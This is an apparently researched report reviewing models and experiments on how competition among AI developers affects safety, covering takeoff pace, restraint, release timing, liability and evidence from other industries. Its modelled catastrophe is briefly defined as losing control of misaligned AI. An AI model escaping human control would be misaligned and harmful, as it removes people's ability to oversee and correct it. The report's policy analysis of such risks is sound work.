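
In the model, a developer in a three-way race is only just willing to spend a month to lower the hazard by 8.3 percent.

1. **If all three slow down together**, delay costs them 0.25 percent a month, because they value later profits less. One of them wins the prize whatever their common pace. They should therefore accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by more than 0.25 percent.
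2. **If each chooses alone**, it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. A month now has to be worth three times as much, 0.75 percent, before the developer accepts it.
3. **If each also competes for the prize**, a month's delay reduces its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times everything a developer expects to get from the race on average, so this costs it 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. With the 0.25 percent for later profits, the delay costs 2.75 percent. Because the developer counts only a third of the hazard, the month has to be worth three times that, or 8.25 percent.

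Discounting and the hazard externality can thus explain why a developer would refuse a month of delay worth less than 0.75 percent, but not why it would go so fast that a month of delay would be worth 8.3 percent. In Gan's model, the remaining 7.5 percentage points must come from the contest for the prize.

That conclusion is partly built into the model. Gan doesn't observe how strongly a head start affects the chance of winning. The model assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and Gan sets the strength of the head-start effect to produce that share. At the resulting value, a developer a year ahead of two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. This is plausible, but the value was chosen to account for whatever part of the research share the other two causes didn't explain. If real developers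 hurry for a reason that the model omits, such as pressure from investors or executives who underestimate the danger, the calculation counts that hurry as an effect of the prize too.

Gan also defines the hazard externality more narrowly than usual, as only the danger that a developer creates for other developers. This leaves out what the public would lose, so even the common rule is designed for what is best for the industry.

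### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The model gives these results for three developers. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
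| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also required developers to give 25 percent of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent chance that racing leads to catastrophe, both in the top row, are inputs to the model, not results. They are judgements about one scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model calculates how much lower the chance of catastrophe would be, under the same assumptions, if developers agreed on a pace.

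The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it almost three-thousandfold over 69 months. By the end, even a research share of 0.06 percent is more computing power than a racing developer uses for research at the start. It is doubtful that investors would pay for that growth in an industry that had nearly stopped improving its products.

The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total drop to the level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total drop. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply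 each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight of every private gain from speed, and most of that gain is the prize.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. The average falls to 44 percent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause. The common rule still lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent.

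### Where the fit fails

Developers don't settle on a research share of 50 percent, however strong the contest is, if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls within fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more danger and delay is worth less. With a 9-month takeoff, for example, a developer whose rivals choose 50 percent does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. Developers also don't settle on 50 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. A month of delay is then worth less than 0.75 percent at that pace, so discounting and the hazard externality would push developers past 50 percent even without a contest.

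Both cases are plausible. Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, a range that includes the 13-month limit. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent, below the other limit. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff, so the danger should be higher than in estimates that allow for slower progress. That seems right, though it leaves open how much higher.

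The contest can still matter when the fit fails. If Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, developers put the maximum of 95 percent into research, and removing the contest still closes about 91 percent of the gap. The contest matters less when the danger is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 15 percent, the contest's share falls to 35 percent, even when it is removed first. People who think AI is only moderately dangerous therefore have less reason to blame the prize for the haste.

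### Larger prizes and more developers

Gan varies the prize while holding the rest of the baseline constant. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, developers put about 8 percent into research and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it makes up three quarters, they put in the maximum of 95 percent and the chance rises to 81 percent. Changing how decisive the contest is, meaning how much a head start helps, has almost the same effect. The chance of catastrophe is 49 percent when the contest is half as decisive and 81 percent when it is twice as decisive. So a market where customers can easily switch to a better, later product should be safer than one where the first product locks them in, even if the two markets are worth the same.

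A larger prize can also make the danger less apparent to developers. Suppose that in the simplified race a safe win is worth 2 instead of 1. The critical market size rises from three developers to four, so four developers would break even instead of expecting a loss. But they would put a third of their resources into speed instead of about a quarter, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 33 percent. The race would be more attractive to investors even though it put everyone outside it in more danger.

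More developers also raise the risk in Gan's model. Two developers put 11 percent of their computing power into research, take about 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four developers put in 95 percent, take under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance. With each added competitor, a developer takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from.

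These figures assume that each developer adds less danger as the number of developers grows, so the industry's total danger stays the same at a given pace. Gan also tests the assumption that every additional developer adds its full share of danger. In that case, a developer has no more reason to hurry with four competitors than with three, and might even slow down a little. The total risk still rises across the numbers Gan tests, from one to five, because something can go wrong at more developers.

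In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a new developer takes resources from the existing ones, while in Gan's it brings its own computing power. Danger rises with the number of developers in both models, which makes the result more credible, although they share the assumption that the winner gets something the others don't.

### When safety research gets better

More effective safety research lowers the risk, but developers respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the pace stays constant. But it also makes delay less valuable to a racing developer, so the developer speeds up, raising its research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between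 a quarter and a third of the gain.

Better safety techniques still reduce risk on net, just as drivers who brake later because their brakes are better may still crash less often. But these techniques make up for less of the danger of a race than people usually hope, and the model gives a rough idea of how much less.

### One careful developer

If a company slows down on its own, its rivals may slow down too, ignore it or hurry to take its place. According to the Harris School, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow if the company's commitment to slowing down is credible, and find that this can leave all the developers better off.

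In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. The baseline happens to lie exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small act of restraint there has no effect on rivals.

Drastic restraint by one developer does lower the risk. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the drop comes from nearly eliminating one of the three sources of danger. Under Gan's formula, the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if the other two didn't respond.

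A developer could use this scenario to argue for or against holding back. Holding back would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points, an enormous benefit if the scenario is right. But the developer would almost certainly give up the prize, and the industry would still be more likely than not to cause a catastrophe.

### Open research

Gan's most surprising result is that developers stop racing if each immediately publishes all its capability findings. They then work from one shared frontier, so nobody can get ahead and research no longer improves a developer's chance of winning. Each developer's research also moves everyone's frontier forward, so the developer shares in the danger of each step to the same extent as in the benefit of arriving sooner. With both causes of the race gone, developers choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone having to enforce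 it.

Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research secret. Foreign competitors, which the model leaves out, can also use what these companies publish.

Other omissions seem just as serious. In the model, catastrophe means losing control of misaligned AI, which leaves out the danger that someone will use published capabilities to attack others. The model's prize also stays the same size when everything is public. A smaller prize would not change the pace in the model, but in practice it might leave nobody able to pay for the safety research that the low risk depends on.

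Partial openness could be worse than none. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes more risks when the runner-up is close. Publishing results a few months late would bring rivals closer while still allowing one to get ahead, which is the dangerous combination in that model. In Gan's model, closeness does no harm in itself. Someone who wants to use openness to slow a race therefore needs to know which model better describes the industry, or else to achieve nearly complete openness.

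### The White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so in the model each developer still loses as much by waiting as before, and the race continues at the same pace.

The audits might still lead developers to do more safety research. Gan tests this with a generous assumption, that every developer raises safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent. The developers then put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change this comparison.

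The test can't show whether the audits find problems, because the model contains no auditors. Auditors who could stop a training run until the company fixed a fault would in practice limit speed, and if all companies had to obey them, the arrangement would start to resemble a common rule. The Accord has no penalties, so it falls short of that.

### Fewer companies, or a limit on all of them?

Both models imply that mergers could make AI safer. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A single developer would bear the whole hazard and have no rival to beat, so it would choose the same slow pace as three developers under the common rule. The rule achieves that pace without a monopoly, which is an important advantage if one agrees with Saeri and colleagues' panel that concentrated power is nearly as dangerous as a race.

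Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. This follows from the critical market size, since extra resources lower the risk only when developers are few. Supporting developers without limiting their number would therefore be a mistake. Gan would instead limit what developers may do with their computing power and let the total grow. Developers can't respond to such a limit by moving resources from safety to speed, as they can when chips are restricted. However, it requires inspectors who can tell capability research from safety research and customer service, and a developer that secretly broke the rule would gain as much as before.

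Rivals that agree to slow their research may break antitrust law. Gan argues that authorities should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed. The Harris School says that such a project could encourage private developers to be more careful, and that Switzerland is working on something similar. In both models an ordinary entrant raises the risk, so the project would have to be cautious enough to offset the risk of adding another competitor. A public developer under political pressure to win would instead make the race riskier.

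Neither model captures much of how developers react to one another over time. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues extend Armstrong's one-shot race, and developers in Gan's model choose a research share and keep it until the end. A real company can see whether its rival has stopped before deciding whether to continue.

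## When do rivals hold back, and when does competition reward safety?

Developers that can respond to each other over time may hold back if their rivals do, and developers that lose money over unsafe products have a reason to make them safer. Three models from 2026 include such effects, and in each, rivalry sometimes leaves safety unharmed or improves it.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to the same maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and AI oversight institutions, rises at a steady pace, slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows as the firm gets further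 ahead of the threshold. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. The first effect is stronger, so both gain when they advance together. There is no finish line, so a firm that pauses falls behind but can start again.

The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If one unit is ten years, an example from the paper works out as follows. Racing, instead of keeping to the threshold, adds about 5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth if both do it. A firm that races while its rival's path stays the same adds 10 points to its own. What the firms do depends on how the yearly risk of disaster in a race compares with these two figures. (The risk rises as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

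- **Below 5 percent a year**, both firms earn more by racing together than by keeping to the threshold together. Either can also secure the racing payoff alone, since its rival can't go faster than the maximum. No promise of restraint holds.
- **Between 5 and 10 percent**, both would rather keep to the threshold, and they can. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that will race whatever happens, so they can also get stuck in a race.
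- **Above 10 percent**, a leader gains by staying on the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down, because it avoids more risk than it gives up in growth. Always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and keeping to the threshold still is.

Suppose the risk is 9 percent, and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of one year's work at full speed. Racing at once is worth 3.45 years of its present profit. If it keeps to the threshold instead, the rival catches up after two years. Should the rival then go on racing, so that the leader has to resume too, slowing down will have been worth only 3.40. If the rival also slows down, it will have been worth 3.70. (The first two values are 0.3448 and 0.3396 in the paper's units, and the third follows from its formulas.)

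A leader choosing between these courses should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will join in. Trust makes much more difference here than in Han and colleagues' short race with a private risk of 60 percent, where no amount was enough. A leader that misjudges its rival here loses its lead, but not a prize it can never win back.

### What counts as low risk

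The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. In the example above, a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe is low enough for them to race, though hardly anyone else would call it low. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted some of society's losses.

If firms put off an agreement to slow down, they may all stop wanting one. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing because it would have to pause for a long time, giving up growth while its existing systems remained dangerous.

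In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier because firms that keep to the safety threshold give up less growth. Gan found instead that developers race harder when safety research improves. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that capability carries no danger up to the threshold, so firms can advance safely as it rises. In Gan's model, some danger is always present and better safety research only reduces it, so developers gain less by waiting.

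A safety researcher might naturally doubt that such a threshold exists. A milder objection, that nobody can say where the threshold is even if it exists, is hard to answer. A firm that thought it was still below the threshold would keep developing, and its rival would conclude that it had broken their understanding. The model rules this out by assuming that both firms always know where the threshold is. Cooperation between firms also doesn't always mean caution. Under some conditions, both earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by staying at it.

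### How secrecy undermines restraint

In the middle range, firms can keep each other on the threshold by threatening to race forever once they see the other depart. The threat works only if each firm notices a departure soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a firm builds a model internally and when it releases the model, which is when its rival first sees it. During the lag, a firm can race unseen and gain a lead that its rival can never close if both race afterwards, because they have the same top speed.

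With a constant risk above the threshold and the other numbers from the example, their formula gives the longest lag at which restraint survives:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint fails at any lag |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 to 11 months |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Restraint can hold at any lag |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. The figures in months and years depend on invented growth and discount rates, so we can't learn much from them about how long real companies can safely keep a model private.

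Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator of AI abilities and risks, such as METR, work inside the company. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take fewer risks when they know less about one another. Those teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that interact repeatedly can use it to check whether a rival has kept its word.

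Firms can also disclose less than in Gan's ideal case of complete openness, because a rival needs to know about a firm's progress but not its methods. The remaining gap is that the model treats an unreleased system as harmless, even though a company that uses a dangerous system internally adds to the risk before any release.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Rivals can also learn from each other's accidents. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms over two periods, each with a system that may be unsafe. In the first period, a firm can either release its system or test it. Releasing shows for certain whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing never rejects a safe system but may miss an unsafe one. If one firm releases first and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the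 other arrives.

The table applies their formulas to three invented cases. Serving the whole market safely for one period earns 1, and an unsafe system that serves the whole market costs its owner 1. In the first two rows, each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the tests are perfect, and the first firm to release keeps 90 percent of the market. In the last row, the chance is 59 percent, the tests miss a fifth of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60 percent.

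| Case | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks, perfect tests | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.268 |
| Identical risks, perfect tests | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.305 | 0.045 |
| Identical risks, imperfect tests | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.066 | 0.164 |

When risks are unrelated and tests are perfect, both firms do best if both wait, and neither gains by releasing early alone. But if each expects the other to release early, both will. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

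With identical risks and perfect tests, the decision about when to release becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm releases early whatever the other does. A firm with a safe system can then be sure that its rival's is safe too, so it expects to face a competitor in the second period, and that makes a head start worth more. When the risks are unrelated, there is a fair chance that the rival's system will turn out to be unsafe and leave the market to the firm.

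The last row shows the opposite distortion. Both firms would earn more if both released early, since they would learn which systems to withdraw. But neither releases, because each would earn even more by letting the other go first. Their systems are identical, so an accident with one reveals everything about the other.

Technological similarity can therefore worsen either problem. Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to rush when a head start is valuable and an unsafe system is less likely, and to wait for each other to go first when the head start is small or the danger is greater. Better tests don't always help, because a firm that can rely on its own tests has less reason to wait and see what happens to others. Similarity is probably high in AI because, as Choi and colleagues point out, developers use much the same methods and many products come from a few underlying models.

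The firms release "too late" here only in the sense that releasing earlier would raise their combined profit. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do great harm to society, the public is usually better off when neither firm releases early, so firms that wait for selfish reasons usually benefit the public too. Learning from a release also requires that people can withdraw the system and limit the damage, so the chance to learn doesn't justify early release when the possible accident is irreversible.

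In a model by Choi and colleagues, liability corrects only part of the problem. A firm should pay for less than the full harm because it receives less than the full benefit. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. That makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm would still like to be first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

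### Safety as something customers buy

A company may invest in safety because unsafe products cost it money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines or lose reputation when this happens. The provider can do safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can add its own.

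An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can serve more customers, some of whom it takes from competitors. The agency gains from the customers it takes, but the industry as a whole does not, so agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. In the race models, developers hurry because they want to take business from rivals, but here agencies take business by being safer.

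How much more the agencies invest in safety depends on how similar their products are. Suppose there are five agencies, and accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety training data doubles. Under Tsoy's formulas, agencies with nearly interchangeable products (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) train on about 1.9 times as much safety data as would be best for industry profit. Agencies with very different products (0.2) train on 1.2 times as much.

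Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. When products are nearly interchangeable, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's safety level by about 20 percent, because each has less profit to protect. The five still invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated, but less than two competing agencies would.

The provider pays for its safety training before it negotiates fees, and then gets only part of the benefit from each agency, so it invests too little. Together, the agencies would pay for more training, but each bargains separately. Suppose the provider captures half the benefit through subscriptions, and quadrupling its data only doubles the data's usefulness to the agencies. If the agencies also do some training themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

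With more customers, the provider does more safety training, since one investment serves all of them. But in this example the best amount for the industry grows in the same proportion, so the provider still does only a quarter of it. With enough customers, the provider may do so much that the agencies don't need to do any themselves. Agencies that switch to a freely downloadable model lose this benefit and generally end up with less safety training in total. Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost.

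These results apply to ordinary errors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety improves smoothly with more data. The main model also has only one provider, whereas frontier developers compete with each other. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which fees fall and safety investment stays the same. But in that version, agencies are matched with a provider before anyone invests, so it can't show what happens when frontier developers compete for customers by releasing sooner.

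### Who sees the harm and who bears it

These models differ from the race models mainly in who bears the harm. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice quickly finds out and loses money, so it will pay for a better one. If the same fault harmed strangers years later, the agency would have no reason to look for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. One of its examples is AI used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The victim is not the customer, who may prefer a product with fewer safeguards. In that case, a company that refuses to weaken its safeguards loses business to its rivals.

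Companies competing for customers have good reason to fix a model that invents facts, because this annoys users, who can quickly compare it with another model. Sales alone give companies little reason to fix a model that might help an attacker build a weapon, because almost everyone who uses it would see no difference from a safer one. Many faults fall between these extremes.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back even without pressure from buyers, because a disaster would ruin both of them. Developers could hold back for a similar reason if one company's accident would damage the whole industry. An anonymous expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel thought that developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Another suggestion in the same set of comments was that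 developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police each other and set minimum standards.

A shared insurer would have a financial reason to inspect its members, whereas most voluntary agreements give no one such a reason. It would work best for accidents that happen often enough to price and are small enough to pay for, and catastrophes are too rare and too large. A company that expects its rivals to bear most of a backlash would also still have some reason to take risks.

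### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can raise safety standards. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) divides the company's founding thesis into two claims. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies build it, so careful companies should stay at the frontier. The second is that companies at the frontier can compete on safety and lead their rivals to raise their own standards, in a "race to the top".

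The case that competition can reward safety is stronger than critics sometimes allow. A leading developer that takes precautions and still sells well shows that they are commercially viable, which makes it harder for rivals to claim otherwise. It can publish its methods, making precautions cheaper for everyone, and give regulators a working example to copy. Customers also push companies to improve. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that complaints about unreliable models get results, and that once one company finds a fix, others come under pressure to match it.

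Customers sometimes reward a company's principles too. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But people could follow that dispute in the news. They would never see a company spend another month testing a model, so the episode is weak evidence that they would reward the extra testing.

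The main difficulty with the argument that competition rewards safety is that rivals have to match what customers notice. They will therefore copy visible features and cheap methods sooner than costly precautions against rare disasters. A company can even beat its rivals by appearing safe while spending less on actual safety.

Staying at the frontier also adds risk, whether or not anyone follows. A careful company close behind the leader still gives the leader a reason to hurry, and in Gan's model a third developer that behaves like the other two makes a catastrophe much more likely. To offset that, a careful entrant would have to behave very differently or change its rivals' behaviour a great deal. Someone who is sure the race would be just as fast without Anthropic can dismiss this risk, so much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true.

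Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for stalling regulation, and thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Dubach also thinks the first half of Anthropic's thesis is holding up but the second looks doubtful. Finding out whether companies have weakened their commitments because of rivals requires evidence of their conduct, which no model can provide.

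Amodei now wants mandatory tests and audits for frontier models, like those for aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release. Such rules could turn a leader's voluntary practice into the legal minimum, but rivals would then adopt it because of the law rather than market pressure.

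## What do experiments and other industries show about rivalry and risk?

Models show that rivalry could make developers careless, but whether it does depends on how people and companies behave. Researchers can't test this directly by changing the number of AI developers and comparing the results. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people play games for small sums, and from other industries in which competition or financial strain has varied between places or over time.

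### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online game adapted from the short race in Han and colleagues' evolutionary model. Two strangers each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each could see the other's past choices and position. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a game was nine rounds.

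The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players won half of that each. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the other player did. But unsafe moves risked a setback, which wiped out a winner's earnings. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

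Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting data, so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also tested whether a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, predicted unsafe play. The data supported neither idea. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

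The researchers added the version with a 10 percent maximum after seeing these results, and in that version the figure was 64 percent. The difference is only just statistically significant. The versions also ran at different times and with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. After adjusting for nationality and other traits, the analysis shows no clear difference.

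The rules may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round game, a player who makes that one move earns 103 units on average if the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent, while a player who stays safe and ties earns 59. The incentive to make one unsafe move is therefore almost the same in both versions. Payoffs differ much more if both players are always unsafe, when each can expect 27 units with the 60 percent maximum and 7 with the 90 percent maximum.

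### How players reacted to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They had not predicted these patterns, so the patterns are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

Players were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. In the two most detailed models, the coefficient for this is 0.61 and 0.64, which means that the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Someone with an even chance of being unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an unsafe one. (These figures are for players who had just been safe themselves.)

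The preregistered statistical model gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.28 (an odds ratio of 1.3) that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. This model accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play. If some pairs are more reckless than others, their members' choices will tend to match even when neither player is reacting to the other, and the other models may wrongly count this as a reaction. But players' reactions to each other could also have made those pairs reckless, in which case 0.28 is too low.

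The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result is significant only in the model that includes players' first moves. When a player had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, a larger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. In the simplest version of the model, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe moves.

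The rules also give players who are behind a reason to be unsafe that has little to do with fear. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units every round by being unsafe, without any risk. A real developer that is behind lacks this protection because its system can still cause a disaster.

A more basic limit is that the competition was the same in every version, with one rival, the same prize and the same advantage in speed. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to each other within a race, but not whether they would be more careful with a smaller prize or without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held the competition constant. They still suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, which may be good advice but isn't something their experiment tested.

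If people do copy their rivals, this could help safety as well as harm it. In the game, players whose rival had just played safe were more likely to switch to safe play. The race to the top that Anthropic hopes for needs something like this, as does the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the players saw every choice their rival made, while companies rarely see how long a competitor spends on testing.

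### Changing the contest

Other laboratory experiments have varied the contest itself. In Fernández Domingos and Han's summary, these show that people often take more risks when the winner gets a larger share of the prize, when they are unlikely to win, or when a gamble can improve their rank. They add that the effect depends on the details of the contest, on gender, and on whether someone has won or lost before.

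A simple example shows why a winner-take-all prize encourages gambling. Suppose you expect to score 50 and your rival is certain to score 60. A gamble would give you a 30 percent chance of scoring 70 and otherwise a score of zero. It cuts your average score from 50 to 21, but raises your chance of winning from zero to 30 percent. You lose nothing by gambling if second place gets no prize, but you would refuse the gamble if the prize depended on your score.

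These contest experiments are some of the best evidence that competition itself can increase risk-taking, because the experimenters set the rules. But gambling in a contest differs from neglecting safety, because the player knows the odds and usually bears any loss alone. Cheating is closer to a company's decision to skip a test, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites several laboratory experiments that link competition to unethical behaviour. Those experiments also used short tasks with modest rewards, so we can't tell from them how strong the effect would be in a company with lawyers, engineers and a reputation to lose.

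### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) use this field to study how racing affects the quality of scientists' work. In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so they should be the most rushed.

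The field suits the question because researchers deposit their structures in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. As the model predicts, structures with more scientific potential attracted more competition, were completed faster and were of lower quality.

Promising structures might also be harder to solve, which would lower the quality of the work even without a race. To test this, Hill and Stein look separately at scientists whose jobs make them less concerned with publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work on promising structures should fall just as much. It falls less, which suggests that racing causes at least part of the decline. But rivals were not assigned at random, so the projects and scientists being compared may differ in other ways.

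Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971. The range is wide because the cost of rushed work is hard to estimate.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that teams who lose these races receive 21 percent fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals. The paper's 2023 version finds that losing reduces their chance of publishing at all by only 2.6 percent, and concludes that the races are not winner-take-all. Scientists seem to rush even though losing is far from ruinous, so a fairly even split of the AI market might not stop developers from rushing.

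Of these cases, structural biology is probably the most like frontier AI research. Small groups of experts pursue goals that their rivals also see as valuable, and each group has to decide when its work is good enough to release. The main difference is in the consequences of a mistake. Another team can redo a poor protein structure, and few people are harmed in the meantime, but a developer that releases a dangerous model may not be able to take it back.

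### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The garages have a reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars in repairs. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less.

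Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010, comparing stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. Each extra rival was associated with an increase of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points in the share of cars that passed, depending on which car and neighbourhood features they controlled for. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so by their estimate an extra rival means that a station passes about one in a hundred of the cars that should fail. The first rival seems to have about three times this effect.

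Bennett and colleagues could not see mechanics cheating, and cars in crowded neighbourhoods may differ in ways that the data miss. Several other findings make cheating the most likely explanation, however:

- Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- New stations responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and often failed within a year or two.
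- Competition had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- The effect appeared only in cars from before 2001, whose results are easier to fake.

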